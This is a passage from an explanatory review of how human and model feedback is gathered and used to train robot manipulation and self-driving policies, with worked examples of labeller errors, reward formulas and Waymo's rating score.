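Adding the comparisons made the model better at ranking attempts by unfamiliar robots. Liang and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Tau was 0.31 with progress labels alone, 0.54 with comparisons added, and 0.64 once the training data also included failed attempts. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.31 means about 66% of pairs were in the right order, and 0.64 means about 82%.

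*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses Google's Gemini to compare segments instead. Gemini is given the first, middle and last frame of each segment, and the policy learns directly from its choices, without a reward model. On four simulated tasks, the trained policies succeeded 70% of the time on average, against 78% with ideal labels and 52% for simple imitation. The 10,000 comparisons took about ten hours, or 3.6 seconds each, which is about as fast as Christiano's contractors but requires no human labeler.

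*FLORA* (Leng, Man and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA, describes the most detailed labelling system so far. A single model is trained to score a whole episode from 1 to 5, grade it against a rubric the user writes, or label each half-second as normal, suboptimal or a failure. "Suboptimal" covers hesitant, imprecise or inefficient movements that the robot can recover from. "Failure" covers major mistakes, unsafe or destructive events, and anything that makes the task impossible to finish.

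The model assigns these step labels in hindsight. It processes 16 seconds of video at a time and discards its labels for the last four, except at the end of the episode, so that it has footage of what each movement led to. Later frames can reveal a mistake, but a later recovery doesn't improve an earlier step's label. If the robot drops the shirt and picks it up again, the drop is still labeled a mistake.

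The table compares FLORA with GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI.

| Judgment | Test | FLORA | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole episode, from 1 to 5 | 2,831 episodes | Off by 0.40 on average | Off by 0.55 |
| Order of attempts by quality | 567 episodes | Tau of 0.72 | Tau of 0.82 |
| Failure steps | 40 episodes | Finds 53.3% | Finds none |
| Rubric with 100 points | 40 episodes | Off by 6.5 | Off by 3.6 |

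GPT-6 Astra is better at ranking whole attempts, but it doesn't label a single failure step correctly. Part of the problem is that it misjudges how bad a step is, since it is nearly as good as FLORA at telling bad steps of either kind from normal ones. Still, a model that judges whole episodes well may be of little use for finding when something went wrong.

FLORA's step labels also need to be used with care, because at most 27% of the steps it labeled as failures in the test were real failures. The test compared labels once per second, at 300 failure steps and 3,942 normal ones. FLORA found 53.3% of the failure steps, or about 160, but it also labeled about 11% of the normal steps as failures, or about 430.

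Some scores for these models are less impressive than they look. FLORA and GPT-6 Astra both score at least 98.9 out of 100 for predicting progress in successful episodes, but the test only checks whether predicted progress rises with time, so a prediction based only on elapsed time would score 100. Robometer's average F1 score for detecting failures in 100 real attempts is 0.81. F1 combines the share of failures found with the share of alarms that are right. Because 70 of the attempts had failed, labeling every attempt a failure would score about 0.82 over the whole set, if F1 was calculated for failures rather than successes.

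FLORA also relies on human step labels. People followed detailed guidelines to label the quality of individual actions in its training data. FLORA can then apply what it learned from those labels to far more video than people could watch.

### False successes

A labeller that mistakes failures for successes does the most damage early in training, when most attempts fail. Suppose it approves 90% of successes and 10% of failures. If a robot succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts, the labeller approves 9 successes and 9 failures, so half of the attempts the robot learns to repeat are failures. Once the robot succeeds in 90 of 100 attempts, the labeller approves 81 successes and one failure.

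Liang's group saw this happen on a real robot that learned while a reward model scored its attempts. With Robometer, success on a one-stage task rose from 20% to 85% in 45 minutes or less. With the model from *RoboReward* (2026), success reached 55%. The RoboReward model often gave the highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. On a two-stage task, Robometer brought success to 70%, while the RoboReward model left it at 20%. Each figure comes from 20 test attempts, so the exact values are uncertain, but the gaps are large.

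RoboReward had reached a similar conclusion after testing 22 models against labels checked by people. It warns that even small reward errors can noticeably affect how much a policy improves.

Training a model on videos of the wrong task teaches it to give no reward for a well-executed grasp of the wrong object. People can also check a sample of the attempts that the model accepts. This takes little time early in training, when the model accepts few attempts and false successes are most common. Checking the sample would show whether the robot has found a new way to get failed attempts accepted.

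### Slow, rough and unsafe successes

A plain success label is the same for a smooth fold and a clumsy one. RECAP's penalty for each step discourages slowness, but it can make the folding rougher, because yanking a sleeve into place saves time. Amin's group had raters judge several aspects of each episode, then combined the answers into one label to calculate the success rates in their paper. A rubric like FLORA's keeps the answers separate. It might give 50 points for a complete fold, 20 for the collar, 20 for not dropping the shirt and 10 for neatness. The rater still watches the episode only once, and the robot can learn that a rough success scores lower than a clean one.

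Unsafe moments are harder to judge from an episode's outcome. If a robot swings its arm just past someone's hand and then folds the shirt perfectly, the episode is a success. Because the shortcut also saved time, RECAP's formula gives the swing a positive advantage. FLORA's rule would label the same swing a failure, because the label depends on the event itself, regardless of how the episode ends. For safety, FLORA's rule is clearly better, although its model misses nearly half of all failure steps.

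Combining the two by subtracting a penalty for every alarm can fail because of false alarms. Suppose each half-second step lowers the score by 1, each alarm lowers it by $P$, and the dangerous short cut saves five steps. The short cut sets off an alarm 53.3% of the time, for an expected penalty of $0.533P$. Normal steps set off false alarms 11% of the time, so the five steps it saves would have lowered the score by an average of $5 + 0.55P$. The short cut therefore scores higher however large the penalty is. A designer could cancel the average effect of false alarms by adding $0.11P$ to the score at every step, if the false alarms are spread evenly.

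RECAP already forces its flag to positive for every human correction. A simpler remedy might be to force it to negative for every step that a model like FLORA labels a failure. Each false alarm would then spoil one training example, and false alarms would not add up over the episode and make the robot hurry. This would need testing, particularly because the policy would still learn from the unsafe steps that the model missed.

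People can help most by reviewing the moments the model flags. In a one-minute episode with no failures, FLORA would wrongly flag about 13 of the 120 half-second steps. A reviewer could check those steps in a few short clips, with enough video around each to see what the arm was doing. Somebody still has to watch a sample of complete episodes, including successful ones, to find the failures the model misses.

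## How feedback is gathered and used for self-driving

A robot learning to fold shirts makes short attempts and often fails, so a success-or-failure label can teach it a lot. Such a label teaches a self-driving car less, because a drive can last half an hour and nearly every drive ends well. At ten decisions a second, a half-hour drive contains 18,000 steps, and a dangerous merge lasting one second takes up ten of them. A drive may also end well by luck, since most reckless merges don't cause a crash.

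### What a thumbs-up per drive teaches

If one half-hour drive in 10,000 is bad and a person labels every drive correctly, each label carries about 0.0015 bits of information on average. The person would have to watch and label about 680 drives, or 340 hours of driving, to provide one bit, which is as much information as the result of a fair coin toss.

Developers mostly want to know whether a new version of the software is better than the old one. Suppose the new version halves the rate of bad drives, from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000. After 240,000 drives with each version, the old one should have about 24 bad drives and the new one about 12. Chance alone typically changes that difference by about 6 in either direction, so a gap of 12 is only just convincing. A person who watched drives for 2,000 hours a year would need 120 years to label them all.

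When bad drives are rare, even a small rate of rater error makes "bad" ratings much less reliable. If one drive in 10,000 is bad and the rater wrongly rates one in every 1,000 good drives as bad, then 10,000 drives produce about ten false alarms and one real bad drive.

People can review far less driving if they are shown only the moments when something difficult happened. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, built a public dataset this way. Software searched 6.4 million miles of driving logs for rare situations, such as animals on the road, cyclists losing control and construction workers directing traffic, and selected 6,888 miles. Human reviewers kept about 30% of these, or 0.03% of the original distance. At an average of 30 miles an hour, the reviewers had about 230 hours of driving to consider instead of 213,000.

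But the software can't flag a danger for human review if it doesn't recognise it, so developers still need people to watch some ordinary driving, chosen at random.

### Rewards that prefer a crash to a parked car

Developers can also avoid human labels by writing a formula that rewards the car at every step. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, audited the formulas in 19 published papers, ten of them in detail. They used eight checks. A formula that fails any of the first four is faulty, while failing any of the other four is a warning.

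| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the formula reward driving habits, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, instead of only results? | 13 of 19 do, and arguably 2 more |
| Does it rank drives as people would? | 7 of the 9 that allowed a calculation prefer a crash to staying parked |
| Does it tolerate only as much risk as people do? | None of those 9 requires safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
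| Can the car exploit a loophole? | One mild case, a racing car that always kept to the middle of the track |
| Does it leave out something important? | Not counted |
| Does it count the same thing twice? | Not counted |
| Did the designers adjust it by trial and error until the car drove well? | All 8 groups that described their process did |
| Does the paper describe the whole task? | 1 of 10 does |

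One of the seven faulty formulas comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The car gets 1 point for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed it gains. It loses up to 0.00002 for collision damage, up to 2 for driving on the pavement and up to 2 for being in the wrong lane. Knox's group applied this to a one-kilometre trip at 60 km/h:

| | Distance | Speed | Damage | Wrong lane | Total |
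|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives safely | 1,000 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Crashes halfway | 500 | 3 | −0.00002 | −2 | 501 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty for a crash would have to exceed 501 points to make crashing worse than staying parked. Even then, driving could score higher on average than parking if the car crashed often, because each safe trip earns 1,003 points. For driving to score higher only when the car crashes less than once in 100,000 km, the penalty would have to be about 100 million points.

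But with a penalty that large, a car that still drives badly would learn never to move. Knox's group suggests starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper size as the car improves.

Under the most cautious of the nine formulas, a car that crashes about once per kilometre would be acceptable. The group estimates that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. These calculations involve guesses about speeds and route lengths, but the formulas are so far off that better guesses would hardly matter.

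The audit is strong evidence that step rewards are hard to write, but not that people struggle to score steps. Its second check relies on an easy human judgment about whole trips, that staying parked is better than crashing.

Some judgments require seeing the whole trip, as another of the group's examples shows. One taxi service always drops its passengers off halfway, and another cancels half its trips but completes the rest. A reward for each metre of progress scores the two services equally, but the researchers would much prefer the second.

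Such formulas are still in use. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a simulator that rewards each step using a weighted sum of terms for progress, staying on the road, time to collision, actual collisions and comfort. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it impractical to check by hand whether such a formula encourages bad driving in complex traffic, and recommends automatic checks. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to improve a driving system after its first training, notes that fixed rules are easy to apply but often miss whether a lane change looks natural or a car gives way at the right time.

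### Waymo's ratings of five-second plans

Waymo asks people about these finer points, but only for a few seconds of driving at a time. Its dataset contains 4,021 recordings of 20 seconds each. Trained raters watch a whole recording, then pick the critical moment, which is the earliest frame in which the problem is visible and the car has started to respond.

A model proposes up to 64 paths the car could take over the next five seconds. Software reduces these to about a dozen varied paths, and the rater chooses three, at least one of which must be good. The rater scores each path from 0 to 10. Scores start at 10, and the rater takes off 2 points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. A path that breaks a traffic law, reacts late and brakes needlessly therefore gets 5, though raters can take off more when a path has several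 faults.

This way of rating avoids several of the usual problems of judging short clips. The rater knows what happened before and after the critical moment, so a path that is about to end in a crash won't look harmless, as it did in the example of the car heading for a wall. The rater also considers safety and efficiency separately before combining them. But the points are questionable, because by the basic deductions alone, a path with one safety violation gets 8, the same as one that brakes unnecessarily and wastes time. The rater decides how much worse a collision scores than a slow reaction.

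Most of these paths are hypothetical, because the real car took only one. Raters compare each path with what other road users did in the recording, but a cyclist might have reacted differently if the car had taken another path.

To score a new driving system, Waymo compares its planned path with the three rated ones. This gives the Rater Feedback Score. At 3 and 5 seconds into the plan, each rated path contributes

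$$s \times 0.1^{\max(d - 1,\; 0)},$$

where $s$ is the rater's score. $d$ is the distance between the two paths divided by the allowed distance, calculated separately for the sideways and forward directions, with the larger result counting. At higher speeds, the allowance is 1 metre sideways and 4 metres forwards or backwards at 3 seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres at 5 seconds. At low speeds it shrinks to as little as half of that. The system gets the best of the three results at each time, and the final score is the average of the two times, or 4 if the average is lower.

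Suppose a plan stays close to a path rated 10 for the first 3 seconds but is 9 metres too far ahead at 5 seconds. It scores 10 at 3 seconds. At 5 seconds, $d = 9/7.2 = 1.25$, so it scores $10 \times 0.1^{0.25}$, or 5.6. If the other two rated paths are far away, the final score is 7.8.

The method can score any number of new plans from a few human judgments, which isn't possible with a label on a finished drive. But no plan can score below 4, so a plan that hits a pedestrian can get the same score as a sensible plan that doesn't resemble any of the three rated paths.

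Xu's group tested the score by adding features that should improve a driving system, such as more cameras, and the score rose from 7.14 to 7.39, as expected. This is weak evidence that the score matches human judgment, because nobody rated the systems' own plans. The group also found that the systems whose plans most closely matched the real car's driving didn't always score best, which is a good reason to collect ratings as well as recordings.

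### Training on the raters' score

Researchers soon began using the Rater Feedback Score as a reward. Poutine, one such system, scored 7.99 in Waymo's 2025 competition, while AutoVLA, which was trained to stay close to the recorded path, scored 7.56. Xu's group attribute the gap mainly to the reward, but the systems were also trained on different data. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) combines the score with a penalty for distance from the recorded path.

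A system trained on the score can learn to exploit it. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies two ways. First, the score checks only the positions at 3 and 5 seconds, so the path can wander between those times. Second, only the best match counts, so the system can aim for whichever highly rated path is easiest to copy.

The paper's solution is to check the position every second and give each rated path a fixed weight that rises steeply with its rating. If the ratings are 10, 8 and 4, one possible setting gives weights of about 88%, 12% and 0.2%. A plan that matches the path rated 8 and is far from the others would then score only about 1, compared with 8 under Waymo's formula, while a plan that matches the path rated 10 would score 8.8. This removes the easy alternative, but it also gives a low score to a plan that people considered quite good.

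Recent improvements are small. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) reports a score of 8.30 on 358 recordings, 0.06 higher than the best of its simpler settings. A rater's smallest standard deduction is a full point, so a 0.06 gap may not reflect a difference anyone would notice.

### Choosing between two paths

In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) chose comparisons over scores because they knew of no accepted way to grade small trade-offs, such as moving slightly out of lane to pass a stopped vehicle. They started from a rule-based score that drops when a car stays more than half a metre from the middle of its lane for over two seconds. Skilled human drivers often broke this rule for good reasons.

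The group collected 5,730 pairs of four-second paths, each with one path that a person had driven and one alternative. The paper's main author chose the better path in each of the 1,166 test pairs. He chose the human driver's path in 92% of pairs that involved a trade-off between lane-keeping and progress, but in 60% of pairs that differed only in progress. How fast a car should go is therefore much harder to judge than whether it should pass a stopped vehicle.

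One person made all of these labels and discarded the pairs he found too ambiguous, so they can't show how well people agree. Song's group then trained a model to make the same choices, and it matched 76% of them. A model that could recognise the human driver's path and always picked it would match 78%.

Most of the training labels came from software. For the trade-off pairs, the group assumed that the human driver's path was better. GPT-5, which had agreed with the author on 82% of the test pairs, labeled the rest. *VL-DPO* (2026) used a vision-language model to choose all the preferred paths, which raised the Rater Feedback Score by 4% compared with imitating the path that people had rated highest. Human ratings may therefore become more important for checking these systems than for training them.

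### TrajHF: teaching a driving style

*Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes TrajHF, a method that uses human feedback to teach a style of driving. Researchers at the carmaker Li Auto and several Chinese research institutes developed it. Imitating many drivers tends to produce average driving, and they wanted a car that would drive more assertively, for example by overtaking a cyclist instead of following behind.

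Most moments of a drive don't reveal a driving style. The group first tried to find the ones that do by hand, but this took too long. They then turned to recordings in which a driver had taken over from the car, and sorted these into six classes, such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative". They used these to develop rules and models for finding similar situations in other recordings. They used more rules to select the key frames, where the car was about to change speed or direction, and people checked a random sample. This produced 4,489 clips of assertive human driving.

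In training, the system proposes eight four-second paths for each situation. The reward for a path is higher the closer it is to the path that the assertive driver took, with half the weight on the average distance and half on the distance at the end. The method then compares the eight rewards with one another:

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{average reward}}{\text{standard deviation of the rewards}}.$$

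If four paths had rewards of −0.5, −1, −1 and −1.5, their advantages would be 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training would make the first path more likely and the last one less likely. A second training term preserves the system's ability to drive normally.

The feedback consists of demonstrations that fit a chosen style. Nobody ranked the system's paths during training, although the paper describes human feedback as rankings or annotations.

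In the final test, five professional annotators compared pairs of plans for 199 situations, without knowing which system had produced each, and chose the one that better fitted the assertive style. They judged TrajHF at least as good as the original system 75% of the time, compared with 65% for a version that simply imitated the same clips. Both figures include ties, and the researchers had picked situations in which the original system was clearly not assertive enough, which left plenty of room for improvement.

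TrajHF also learned the style without getting worse at normal driving. In normal situations, its average distance from the human driver's path fell from 1.04 to 0.91 metres, while the imitating version's rose to 1.23. But TrajHF's proposed paths became less varied, and none of these tests measured whether passengers would feel safe in the more assertive car.

Yang's group lists several related methods, including one that adapts a car to an individual driver's habits and spoken or written wishes. These papers show what researchers at car companies are testing, which may differ from what the companies use in the cars they sell.

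### Takeovers by safety drivers

A person supervising a self-driving car gives feedback whenever they take the wheel, with no extra work. If they take over once in a half-hour drive, the takeover marks one of 300 six-second stretches. This provides up to 8.2 bits of information, compared with at most 1 bit from rating the whole drive good or bad.

Takeovers don't always mean the car made a mistake. *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (2021) analysed written reports of disengagements and found that test drivers had started more than 80% of them, because they felt uncomfortable or wanted to be safe. This caution is sensible, since a needless takeover wastes only a few seconds, while failing to take over when necessary can kill someone. A car that learns to avoid every takeover could become too timid, although drivers also take over when a car is too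 hesitant.

Takeovers are a poor measure of safety. California requires companies to report how far their cars drive per takeover, but Knox's group points out that this figure can improve while collisions rise if drivers intervene less.

*DRARL* (2025) tries to identify takeovers that had no real cause by checking whether anything around the car was behaving unusually. It recognised 92.5% of 2,400 frames from such takeovers, and 99.7% when it considered only objects within 20 metres. This limit is risky because a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 20 metres in less than a second and a half. A filter that dismisses more takeovers will recognise more of the needless ones, but it may also dismiss some that prevented a crash.

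Takeovers also come late because the driver has to notice that something is wrong, decide to act and then steer or brake. At 50 km/h, a two-second delay means the correction starts 28 metres further down the road than it should. A car that imitates the driver's correction learns to brake late too.

Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, address both problems with 11,162 takeovers from production vehicles in three Chinese cities. Their method works as follows:

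1. It copies the driver's correction and moves it earlier by 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 seconds. It adds these five paths to the car's own 32 plans and random variations of them.
2. It trains a scoring model to favour paths close to good driving, and to give lower scores to what the car did in the six seconds before a takeover.
3. For those six seconds, it replaces the recorded path with the highest-scoring alternative, but only if the alternative is clearly better.
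4. It retrains the car's planning software on the result.

The third step matters when the driver took over needlessly, because the method can keep the original path or choose another of the car's own plans. In one test, it replaced about a third of the paths recorded before takeovers. It worked slightly worse when it replaced every path that had a higher-scoring alternative.

The researchers tested the retrained software in simulations of 587 difficult situations reconstructed from other takeovers. It got through 81.6% of them without a collision or other failure, compared with 70.9% for the original software and 75.3% for software that imitated the drivers directly. When other cars cut in, the new method raised the success rate from 87% to 93%, while direct imitation lowered it slightly.

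Moving the corrections earlier by up to 1.5 seconds gave an overall success rate of 76%. Adding shifts of 2 and 2.5 seconds raised it to 81%, which suggests that drivers' corrections often come at least two seconds too late. The other vehicles in the simulation followed their recorded paths whatever the car did, so the results may not carry over fully to real traffic.

Not all takeovers are responses to danger. In this study's raw data, 36% concerned navigation, such as missing a turn, 34% concerned lane changes and 22% concerned avoiding obstacles. A system that treats them all as the same kind of failure would not distinguish getting lost from nearly hitting someone. *TakeAD* (2025) also trains a car on takeovers. The car first learns to imitate the expert's correction, then to prefer that correction to what it would have done otherwise. This method works well only if the expert was right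 to take over.

### What passengers can report

A passenger can feel things that don't show up in a video. Song's group left comfort out of their analysis because it is subjective and hard to judge by looking. Knox's group give the example of a driver who brakes later than the passenger would like. The passenger briefly fears that the driver hasn't seen the car in front, which makes the ride unpleasant even though the braking turns out to be safe.

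A passenger could press a button during the ride to mark a moment when the car braked late. A passenger who rated the ride at the end might forgive the late braking, knowing by then that it had caused no harm. Developers can use the button presses to find what to fix and the final rating to judge how much it mattered. If passengers follow the peak-end rule, though, the final rating will hardly reflect how often the car braked late.

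Knox's group consider averaging the ratings passengers give at the end of each ride, but they worry that such surveys are biased and would annoy people if they came after every trip. They suggest looking at whether passengers use the service again. This requires no survey, but a passenger may leave because of the price, and the decision to leave doesn't show which ride put them off. If passengers are asked to press a button to report faults, one who is reading may miss a dangerous moment, and one who has to keep watch may feel more nervous than usual.

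### Choosing a label for each aim

For avoiding collisions, the most useful human feedback covers the few seconds around a takeover or around a moment found by searching the logs. Whole-drive labels are almost useless because nearly all of them are "good", and the bounds proved by Liu and colleagues favour shorter segments in that case. A program can detect actual collisions in a simulator, so people's time is better spent on near misses and on situations that the simulator gets wrong.

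Checking whether a car follows traffic rules takes less human judgment. Software can check at every step whether the car is speeding or running a red light, and record exactly when it broke a rule. People are needed to judge exceptions, such as crossing a line to give a cyclist more room, and can usually do so from a short clip.

People can judge driving style most easily by comparing two paths in a situation where drivers would reasonably differ. But a few seconds of driving can't show whether a car overtakes once in half an hour or at every opportunity. A developer who wants an assertive car that isn't exhausting to ride in should also ask people to judge longer stretches of driving.

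Whole-ride ratings make the most sense for judging comfort, because passengers have already sat through the ride and can answer a single question in a few seconds. The ratings can also capture sickness caused by twenty minutes of small movements that seem harmless in a clip. To find the cause, developers would still need to know when the discomfort began, either from the passenger or the car's record of its braking and turning.
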